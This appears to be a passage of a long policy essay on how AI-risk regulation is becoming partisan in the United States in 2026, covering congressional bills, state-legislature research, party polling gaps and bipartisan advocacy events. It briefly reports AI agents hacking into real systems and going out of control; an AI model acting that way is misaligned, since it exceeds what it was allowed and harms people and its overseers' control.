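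Republican leaders have not put these bills to a vote. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026 without reaching the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill within a week. Five days later, senators expected none of the bills from Hawley, Kennedy and Bernie Sanders to move (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said he would call a vote "if we had the solution," but wanted a summit with Trump and the companies first. The House then left for six weeks of campaigning.

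### Democrats take up the issue

The most drastic proposal came from the left. In September 2026 Sanders, an independent senator who votes with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban AI that far surpasses people, pause the development of advanced AI and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. Sanders has also made a joint appearance with Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

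Most Democrats did not go that far. In mid-September, Basu described the party as alarmed by the companies' warnings but split on whether to shut the technology down. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona called AI "a true existential threat" but asked only for a select committee. Barack Obama was privately urging his party to make AI a top priority.

Several likely presidential candidates took up AI risk within days of each other. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight and kill switches. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania called for federal rules that "prioritize safety above all else." Senator Jon Ossoff told a rally in Georgia, which Trump won in 2024, that a capable president would send inspectors into AI companies and seek an international treaty. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed that AI companies pay into a fund for workers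 whom AI leaves worse off.

Some of these politicians used to be more skeptical. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco, had called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed." But Musk, soon to be one of Trump's largest donors, supported it. Newsom's change of position shows that Democrats had no fixed view on AI risk until quite recently.

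Speaking up can also hurt a Democrat politically. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, championed an AI safety bill. AI companies that objected to it spent millions against him in a 2026 congressional primary, which he lost. At a rally that September in a closely contested New York district, the Democratic candidate Cait Conley drew cheers for promising to ban data centers but did not mention the risks of AI itself. Colvin reports that some local candidates feared similar spending against them.

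Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but AI decided few contests beyond some local races and ballot measures, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) in Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) found that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. These concerns could lead to new AI laws, but they differ from the fear of losing control of AI.

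That fear became more prominent later in the month. On November 24, Axios reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly doubted that their strongest models were safe to release. The next day, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) quoted four senators who wanted immediate action. Kelly asked for "independent examiners" inside the companies, and Sanders asked for a pause. Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it indefensible to wait until the following year, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland said Congress had to act. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, another possible presidential candidate, set out his own plan for regulation.

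All four senators belong to or vote with the Democratic Party, but the article was about Democrats, so we can't infer from them how Republicans reacted. The larger concern is who becomes famous for the issue, because the politicians who set off backlash in Nicholson's experiments were presidents and presidential candidates. Many Republicans may have no strong feelings about Shapiro or Moore today, but they will about whichever Democrat wins the nomination in 2028. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026) already calls AI "a threshold issue" in that race.

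### Three bills and one Republican sponsor

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals Congress had by early December for regulating the most advanced AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table lists them alongside the earlier proposals.

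| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Create a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems |
| Kill switch bill | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Require a human-operated shutdown |
| Testing plan | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) | Make companies test for and report catastrophic risks |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI |
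| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (D) | Create a regulator and outside evaluations, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (D) | Require approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Put government evaluators inside companies and set binding safety standards |

Of the three main bills, only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and its one Republican sponsor is Celeste Maloy of Utah. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, helped lead the original FRONTIER Act but has not joined the revised one. Lori Trahan, its Democratic sponsor, says she and Obernolte are still talking.

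Republicans don't always drop out as bills get tougher. Maloy, a Republican, put her name to the bill that Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three. It would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of AI research, and could in effect ban fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

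None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote was an early sign of that shift.

Starting in January, Democrats will have the power to schedule votes. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats can't easily use budget reconciliation, as they did for the 2022 climate law, because AI safety rules are mostly not about taxes or spending. Trump can also veto whatever passes. A bill with one Republican sponsor in the House is therefore still far from becoming law.

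Democrats have become the most visible politicians warning about AI risk, and the Republican president has ridiculed the idea, which resembles the climate debate in the autumn of 1997. But the parties in Congress are much less divided on AI than they were on the environment by then. Congress has hardly voted on AI risk, so nobody can score members on it as the League of Conservation Voters does on the environment. The first floor votes under the new majority will be a better test than public statements, because they will show how many Republicans still support regulation when Trump objects and Democrats would get the credit.

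### How a new issue becomes partisan

Some state legislatures regulated AI years before Congress seriously tried to. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff asked why only some of these legislatures' debates stayed bipartisan. They emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and got answers from 129, in 44 states. They also read the testimony and voting records behind AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. They identified four things that can trigger partisanship: rival definitions of the problem, the policy tools a bill uses, the groups that take part, and the policy area in which politicians place the issue.

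The survey is small, and only about 2 percent of the legislators replied, perhaps because the others cared less about AI. About 43 of the respondents were Democrats, so the survey could easily miss a 15-point gap between the parties. The lack of a party difference reported by Jacobson and colleagues is therefore weak evidence of agreement. The debates are more informative, but there were only a few, and all of them ended in a law. Bills that failed because of partisan conflict do not appear in the study.

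In 2019, Idaho legislators considered a bill to regulate software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Its Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, and his allies first argued that such software could be racially biased. After some legislators denied that there was any bias, supporters defined the problem as secrecy instead. Chaney said, "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box." He dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias but kept one that opened it to public inspection, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. Two years later, a Colorado bill about racial discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote.

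National politicians also argued about bias first. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* describes how, by 2024, "AI safety" could mean preventing human extinction, stopping discrimination or blocking false information. Musk and other critics on the right saw companies' chatbot filters as "woke" censorship. At a 2025 summit in Paris, Vance said he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. A Republican could reject efforts to filter out bias and false information without having any view on whether AI might escape human control.

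The warnings of September 2026 concerned AI agents that hacked into real systems, which is closer to Idaho's black box. The problem was new and neither party had a settled answer to it, which may be why Hawley, Rogers and Sanders could all describe the danger in similar terms. Trump's post threatened this agreement by including AI risk in a list of what he sees as Democratic hoaxes against him. If Republicans come to see AI risk that way, believing in it would mean siding with his accusers.

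In the survey, 67 percent of Democratic legislators preferred formal government regulation of AI, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Most of the other Republicans preferred looser oversight. In 2019, with support from both parties, Illinois required employers to tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. A 2021 amendment made some employers report the race of the people they interviewed and hired. A small group of Republicans voted against it, even though it had no enforcement provisions. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that the earlier agreement was partly an illusion, because Democrats may have wanted a first step toward stricter rules while Republicans may have hoped to prevent them.

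The same illusion may be present in Washington. Nearly everyone, including the Trump administration, can support voluntary testing. The harder question is whether the government can stop a release. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. If they are right, the two sides are closer in practice than in their statements, and Republicans may find it easier to vote for a power their president already exercises. Some Republicans already support mandatory oversight, including Hawley, who has asked for it since 2023, and now Maloy.

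When asked whom to listen to on AI, Republican legislators ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. In Colorado's debate over an insurance bill, the witnesses split predictably. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the bill or asked for big changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. When the state debated facial recognition a year later, six academics supported restrictions, an association of police chiefs favored a pause, and only two witnesses spoke against one. Some Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for the facial recognition bill.

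The two bills also covered different subjects, and the second applied to the government rather than to private business, so the academics may not deserve all the credit. In Idaho, the bill's most useful ally was a trade group for bail insurers, who stood to lose money if courts relied on the software and released more defendants, so Republicans could support regulation there and still side with an industry.

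By this reasoning, Amodei's and Altman's calls for oversight should have persuaded many Republicans, and Rogers credited Amodei with convincing him. But other Republicans have distrusted the companies' motives. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, argued that if the companies thought progress was too fast, they could slow down themselves. Trump's allies in venture capital suspect that the biggest companies want rules that would protect them from competitors. Some AI companies also paid to defeat Bores while others asked for regulation, so Republicans who want to follow business on AI can find companies on either side.

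AI can fall under policing, employment, defense or education, and each area has its own partisan history. In the survey, 51 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits. For autonomous weapons, the figures were 65 and 29 percent. But the parties largely agreed about recommendation systems on social media (53 and 48 percent) and self-driving vehicles (28 and 31 percent). Jacobson and colleagues call it "subsystem shopping" when politicians look for the policy area where a proposal will meet the least resistance. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, which made it harder to treat as another dispute about crime.

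The policies that politicians pair with AI risk affect issue ownership, the public's belief that one party handles an issue better than the other. Kelly's fund for workers ties AI to labor policy, where Democrats usually have an advantage. El-Sayed combined a call to halt advanced AI research with proposals for a new regulatory agency and bans on using AI to deny medical care or make hiring decisions. These may all be good ideas, but a Republican who worries about losing control of AI has to accept much of the Democratic platform to agree with El-Sayed.

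Trump usually presents AI as a matter of economic growth and competition with China, which makes safety rules look like a handicap. But he also treated it as a national security issue when he put the director of national intelligence in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. Republicans are comfortable with national security issues, and many of them already accept strict government control of dangerous technology. In December, members of both parties attacked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, at congressional hearings about whether the company's chips had reached China. Their anger had little to do with AI risk, but it shows that Republicans in Congress will confront a leading AI company over what they see as a security issue.

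## What Republican and Democratic voters think about AI

Democratic and Republican voters disagree much less about AI than about climate change, but the gap depends heavily on the question. In 2026 surveys, the two groups differed by about 5 points on whether Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI, and by more than 20 points on whether AI is developing too fast.

### Concern about AI

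Republicans used to worry about AI more than Democrats did, but by June 2025 the two parties were about equally worried. Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 59 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats were more concerned in 2023, compared with 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats in June 2025.

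The national figure has hardly changed since then. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, puts it at about half, and TechSpot's *Pew survey* puts it at 52 percent. But Democrats and Republicans could have moved in opposite directions without changing the national figure much.

Other polls from 2026 suggest that Democrats are now more worried than Republicans. In June, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters for its *AI Toplines*. It found that 61 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. Four months later, the progressive polling project Navigator Research found that 46 percent of Democrats and 34 percent of Republicans were more anxious than hopeful (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

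The widest gap on concern comes from a September poll for The Economist. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* reports that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. The 29 percent excludes Republicans who consider the risks real but less than "very serious," so the 24-point gap probably exaggerates the disagreement about whether AI is dangerous at all.

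Most of these questions don't separate AI risk from other worries. Someone can fear losing a job to AI without believing that AI could cause human extinction. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from early 2026, found that 50 percent of employed Democrats and 32 percent of employed Republicans worried about losing work to AI. Fear of unemployment may explain part of the party gap in concern about AI.

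Many Americans take the risk of extinction seriously when a pollster raises it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 52 percent worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own.

Few voters treat AI as urgent. In a May and June 2026 poll for The Argument, a political magazine, 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain, in *NEW POLL*). In Navigator Research's surveys, the share who wanted AI among the government's top five priorities rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 21 percent in October 2026. Voters who have recently begun to care about AI may not have firm views on it, so cues from politicians could still change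 many minds.

### Regulation

Majorities in both parties want more regulation of AI. In a survey of 1,330 citizens commissioned by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate it. Republicans who like Trump have a reason to say that his government has done enough, so the 24-point gap may overstate the disagreement about AI policy.

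When AIPI asked people to choose between a formal safety review of the most advanced AI models and a system that relied mostly on companies to test their own, 76 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of Republicans chose the review. The poll included about 350 people from each party, so the 12-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points.

The parties were closer still on losing control of AI. Eighty-seven percent of Democrats and 82 percent of Republicans agreed that Congress should address the risk, and 84 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans said companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. But these statements were easy to agree with. The one about Congress began with the claim that there was "a serious risk of losing control," and neither mentioned a drawback.

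The parties differed more on harder choices. When the only alternative was no regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans favored a temporary ban on building more powerful AI. When the alternative was required safety measures, only 26 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans chose the ban. A ban can therefore look popular or unpopular in a poll depending on the alternative offered.

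Navigator Research found in October that 74 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans wanted more regulation of AI. Overall support was 66 percent, up from 60 percent the previous December. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found 64 percent support in September. Rasmussen pays for its own polls, which tend to favor Republicans more than most polls do. Since pollsters with different leanings got nearly the same result, bias is unlikely to explain much of the support for regulation.

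### Trust in companies and the government

Democrats want more AI regulation than Republicans do but have less confidence in the government to carry it out. In 2024, under President Biden, Republicans were less confident than Democrats. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence that year in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, the figures were 61 percent for Republicans and 74 percent for Democrats.

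Trust in the CDC shifted similarly when the presidency changed hands. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 54 percent of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while only 36 percent trusted the United States, so Democrats have not turned against regulators in general.

Views of AI companies have also become partisan. In 2024, 60 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Two years later, that share had fallen to 53 percent among Republicans and risen to 65 percent among Democrats.

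A poll of companies' reputations by Axios and the polling firm Harris found a gap of the same size for OpenAI. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in May 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also grew. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point. The company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to remove safeguards against using its AI for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons.

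The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that voters notice how companies get along with Trump. But these gaps can't show whether Republicans came to like OpenAI more, Democrats came to like it less, or both. Few voters were reacting to the companies' leaders, since Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 65 percent of Americans were unfamiliar with Sam Altman and 83 percent with Dario Amodei.

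### Slowing down

Republicans are more reluctant than Democrats to slow AI down, though about half think it is moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans held that view. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, polled 2,140 adults in late September.

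A July YouGov poll had found a smaller gap on a similar question, with 68 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans saying AI was advancing too quickly. Between the two polls, AI company employees issued their warnings, Trump called AI risk a hoax, and several leading Democrats took up the issue. The party gap grew from 12 to 22 points, and a shift among Democrats accounted for 8 points of the increase. Strong Democrats also moved more than strong Republicans did during the 1997 Kyoto campaign.

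But two polls by different firms are weak evidence of a trend. About one in ten people in the YouGov poll gave no opinion, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll answered. That difference alone could have raised the "too fast" share in both parties. If it did, Democrats moved less than the figures suggest and Republicans moved more. The national share hardly changed, from 63 percent in July to 64 percent in September.

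Much of the disagreement over slowing AI down may be about China. A Politico poll in September found that 63 percent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether the country should slow down to reduce that risk even if it might fall behind (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead of China and other countries.

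Support for caution was much higher in a Fox News poll nine months earlier. In that poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development that managed the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, *Fox News Poll*, 2025). Opinion may have changed since then, but Fox also didn't tell respondents that being careful could mean falling behind. Many people want both safety and a lead over China. In the Quinnipiac survey, nearly 8 in 10 Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development, while 69 percent said it was important to stay ahead of China (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*, 2026).

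China is also Trump's main argument against slowing down, so Republicans may have taken this view from him, though they could have reached it on their own. In AIPI's June survey, 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats supported restrictions on sharing AI technology with China and other rivals.

### Compared with climate change in 1997

The table shows the party gap on the main questions, with the organization that sponsored each poll.

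| Question | Sponsor | Democrats, % | Republicans, % | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited, June 2025 | Pew | 51 | 50 | 1 |
| AI's risks are very serious, September 2026 | The Economist | 53 | 29 | 24 |
| More anxious than hopeful, October 2026 | Navigator | 46 | 34 | 12 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI, February–March 2026 | Annenberg | 77 | 53 | 24 |
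| Prefer a formal review of advanced models, June 2026 | AIPI | 76 | 64 | 12 |
| Want more regulation, October 2026 | Navigator | 74 | 61 | 13 |
| Little or no confidence in AI companies, February 2026 | Pew | 65 | 53 | 12 |
| Little or no confidence in government on AI, February 2026 | Pew | 74 | 61 | 13 |
| AI is developing too fast, September 2026 | AP-NORC | 76 | 54 | 22 |

Just before the Kyoto campaign, strong Democrats and strong Republicans were 5 points apart on whether the world had been warming. Every 2026 gap in this table is more than twice as large. These gaps are closer to the 18-point gap Krosnick and colleagues found after the campaign. The 1997 figures also covered only strong partisans, who usually disagree more than other members of their parties.

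The comparison is loose because the climate question was about a fact, while the AI questions are about feelings, trust and policy. The questions on AI regulation are better matched with the question of whether the government should limit air pollution by businesses. Strong partisans were 4 points apart on that question before the Kyoto campaign and 14 points apart after it. The 12- and 13-point gaps on AI regulation are again closer to the later figure.

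So Republicans and Democrats are probably already further apart on AI than they were on climate change in the summer of 1997, when they nearly agreed. But the parties have since moved apart on almost everything, and a 12-point gap is small by current standards. In Gallup's 2026 polling, the gap on whether humans are the main cause of warming is 62 points.

### Which voters moved, and why

The polls provide some evidence that Republicans are following Trump and that Democrats are reacting against him, but little evidence that Republicans are reacting against Democrats.

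Republican concern about AI fell between 2023 and 2025, as Trump returned to power and embraced the AI industry. Biden issued his executive order on AI in the same period, so the fall could also be a reaction against him. Concern could also have fallen because voters who liked AI joined the Republican Party or worried voters left it.

In Navigator's surveys, Republicans who viewed AI favorably outnumbered those who viewed it unfavorably by 17 points in December 2025. In September 2026, when the employees' warnings were in the news, 47 percent of Republicans viewed AI favorably and 48 percent unfavorably. In early October, days after Trump's meeting and accord with AI executives, favorable views were ahead again, by 15 points.

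Republicans seem to have followed Trump, but other people must have warmed to AI too. The balance of opinion among all Americans improved by 10 points between September and October, and Republicans' 16-point rise could explain all of that only if they made up more than 60 percent of the sample. Also, 59 percent of Americans told Navigator Research that they had heard little or nothing about Trump's order to rename AI "super intelligence." Opinion may have improved simply because the warnings faded from the news.

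*Trump and AI*, a poll of likely voters taken on September 15 and 16, the same week as Trump's "hoax" post, suggests that many Republicans had not yet received his cue. It names neither its pollster nor its sponsor. Among Republicans, 42 percent thought Trump put innovation ahead of safety, 28 percent thought he put safety first, and 30 percent weren't sure. Asked for their own priority, 73 percent of Republicans and 80 percent of Democrats chose safety. Trump's performance as president had the approval of 77 percent of Republicans, but only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI, and most of the rest were unsure. Zaller's model suggests that more Republicans may come to agree with Trump once they learn that he opposes slowing AI down.

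Democrats' reaction to Trump can't explain most of the rise in their concern about AI. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023, while Biden was president, and has risen more slowly since. The reaction to Trump better explains their loss of confidence in the government, which came after he took office. But Democrats may be reasonably judging how his administration has handled AI, rather than reflexively opposing anything he supports.

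The growing share of Democrats who think AI is moving too fast is harder to explain. In September 2026, Democrats heard Trump dismiss the danger and heard their own leaders and AI company employees warn about it. They may have been following their party's leaders, reacting against Trump or responding to the news.

There is little sign that Republican support for AI regulation dropped after leading Democrats took up the issue, as it should have if Republicans were reacting against Democrats. In June, 64 percent of Republicans preferred a formal review of advanced models, and in October, 61 percent wanted more regulation. The questions differ too much to rule out a small backlash, but a large one would probably have shown up. Both polls also came before Democrats won Congress, and no Democrat was as closely identified with AI risk as Al Gore was with climate change.

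### Which party voters trust on AI

Voters don't clearly trust either party more on AI. In mid-September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which 42 percent of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40 percent trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error. A week later, Rasmussen Reports announced that Democrats had a "significant advantage" on the issue. Three more polls came out over the following month, including Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026).

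| Poll | Democrats, % | Republicans, % | Any other answer, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, released September 15 | 40 | 42 | 18 |
| Quinnipiac, released September 29 | 42 | 29 | 29 |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 23 | 21 | 56 |
| Navigator, October 1–5 | 32 | 23 | 44 |

Democrats may have gained ground after Trump's "hoax" post. The New York Times/Siena poll came out just as that argument was starting, and Rasmussen began interviewing the next day. But a sharp swing toward the Democrats should have given them more than the 2-point lead AP-NORC found.

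The wording of the questions probably explains more of the difference between the polls. In AP-NORC's poll, 39 percent said they trusted neither party, and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only if people volunteered it, so more people picked a party. Some may have named the party they preferred in general. Democrats' 13-point lead on AI in that poll was close to their 12-point lead in the race for the House.

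Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans trusted their own party more than the other on AI, and roughly 3 in 10 in each party trusted neither (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Navigator Research found that 44 percent of Americans trusted neither party on AI or had no opinion, compared with 20 percent on immigration.

Republicans and Democrats differ far more when a question names politicians than they do on any AI policy. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump on each of eight issues. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight. Respondents were comparing two politicians, so the result doesn't show whether either one's support for a policy would change what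 voters think of it.

### No experiment on politicians and AI safety

No published experiment appears to have tested how a politician's name affects support for an AI safety proposal. The closest study, *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), surveyed people in Germany and the United States about moderating what AI systems produce, for example to make them safer or less biased. Supporters of the German Greens and the US Democrats were more likely than other parties' supporters to favor all four kinds of moderation in the survey. The paper's explanation is partly that supporters take cues from party leaders, but the survey didn't vary those cues, so it's also possible that people who already favored moderation were drawn to those parties.

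Some of AIPI's questions mentioned who was behind a proposal. When told that White House officials were considering a formal safety review of advanced models, 64 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans supported it. A bill in Congress to require safety tests, described without naming a sponsor, had 72 percent support in both parties. A bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, described with one named sponsor from each party, had support from 68 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans.

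These results are encouraging for anyone hoping to keep AI safety bipartisan, but they don't test party cues. Everyone answered all three questions, and the proposals differed. The White House question also didn't mention Trump. A proper test would describe the same proposal to everyone and randomly attribute it to Trump, a well-known Democrat, politicians from both parties or nobody. Nicholson ran this kind of experiment on immigration in 2008, and researchers could run one on AI within days using an online survey.

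## How AI safety groups choose political messengers

AI safety groups have had to choose messengers without an experiment to guide them. Several have recruited well-known people from the left and the right and presented them together, hoping to keep the issue from becoming associated with one party.

### Signatures from both sides

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit headed by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The first signatories included the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, also signed, as did five Nobel laureates.

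The statement resembles a consensus cue, but signers Bannon, Beck and Rice held no office and would never have to vote on a ban. A Republican who saw Bannon's name on it learned his view, but not where the party's leaders stood.

The institute brought organizations into its next project, a declaration of more than 30 principles that it helped coordinate in March 2026. Labor unions and faith groups supported the declaration, along with Bannon and a number of progressives, according to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). The principles covered human control of AI, companies' liability and the concentration of power. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes the institute's head of communications as saying that no other issue had Bannon, Beck, Bernie Sanders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader "fighting for the same thing."

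A broad declaration is easier to sign, but a signature on it is weaker evidence of the signer's views on AI risk. That tradeoff may be worthwhile, because few voters start from a fear of extinction. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, told the Inquirer that the public ranked existential risk last among possible concerns about AI. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports the institute's own poll of 1,004 likely voters, in which more than eight in ten wanted human oversight of AI and accountability for companies. Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements, so the result depends on how attractive the alternatives sounded.

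### Sanders and Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly

On September 15, 2026, the day after Donald Trump called AI risk a hoax, the institute put Sanders and Bannon on stage one after the other at a Washington hotel. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that several hundred people attended this "Pro-Human Assembly." Unlike the earlier statement, the event drew serving politicians from both parties. The Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Chip Roy spoke, as did the Democrats Richard Blumenthal and Greg Casar.

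Sanders and Bannon agreed about the danger and about the power of AI billionaires, but wanted different responses. Sanders wanted Congress to act, and he asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI. Bannon thought Congress would take too long and wanted Trump to use executive power. He also wanted to cut China off from American chips and the rest of the industry before turning to rules at home (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). It is hard to see how the United States could cut China off and also persuade Xi to sign a treaty.

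Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue but "as American as apple pie." In the same speech he called Trump's ignorance of the subject "truly embarrassing." A Republican viewer would have received a bipartisan cue and a hostile one within minutes. Bannon tried to repair this by praising Sanders's summary of the risk, acknowledging that they disagreed about the president, and saying they were trying to rise above partisanship (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*).

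The conservative press was divided. Leonard (2026) called the movement "a massive gift to the Chinese Communist Party" in a Washington Examiner article, *The unholy alliance against American progress on AI*. He attacked Sanders as a Marxist and Bannon for his ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, so Bannon's presence gave him a second target and did nothing to protect the cause. The American Conservative, a magazine closer to Bannon's brand of populism, was friendlier. The day after the event, it published *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, in which Nicastro (2026), one of its senior editors, argued that a political response to AI was increasingly urgent.

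Ten days later, Day (2026), another senior editor there, took the same side in *The Left Is Right About AI*. He said he was writing against "a developing right-wing consensus" that fear of AI was foolish or worse, and that the magazine's executive director disagreed with him. Real incidents in which AI agents had gone out of control helped persuade him. It is encouraging that a conservative accepted the argument from a liberal columnist he dislikes. But he felt he had to present his view as a confession, and his headline treats concern about AI as the left's position.

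On the left, Janssen (2026) was sympathetic in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* but doubted that the event would lead to concrete action. She wrote in a New Republic newsletter sponsored by the American Federation of Teachers, whose president had spoken at the event. The harshest response came from further left, where the World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) accused Sanders of legitimizing "the fascist right" by appearing with Bannon. The site is also hostile to the Democratic Party, so it is a poor guide to what Sanders's supporters thought.

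These articles show how a few writers reacted. Nobody seems to have measured whether the event changed what Republican or Democratic voters think about AI.

### Public First's record in the 2026 elections

Public First spends money to support candidates rather than giving them a platform. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead the group, which is unrelated to the polling firm of the same name. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reports that Public First campaigns for candidates who support AI safeguards and that the AI company Anthropic gave it $20 million.

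Its main opponent is Leading the Future, which favors looser federal rules and got most of its money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from technology investors. Both groups are super PACs, political funds that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

In the first primaries, in March 2026, three Republicans backed by Leading the Future did well in Texas and North Carolina, while Public First had mixed results. But Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by the industry's super PACs lost in the general election. The super PACs also lost the South Carolina race they had spent the most on. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. The AI policy newsletter Transformer also judged that pro-safety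 groups had done well.

It is harder to establish how Public First's Democrats and Republicans each fared. *Election results*, from Molly White's tracker of technology money in politics, would be a good place to start. But even a complete tally could mislead, because Democrats won both houses by wide margins. Suppose a fund backed ten Democrats and ten Republicans in close races, and its advertisements had no effect. In a year like 2026, eight of the Democrats but only two of the Republicans might win, and the fund would appear to be much better at electing Democrats than Republicans.

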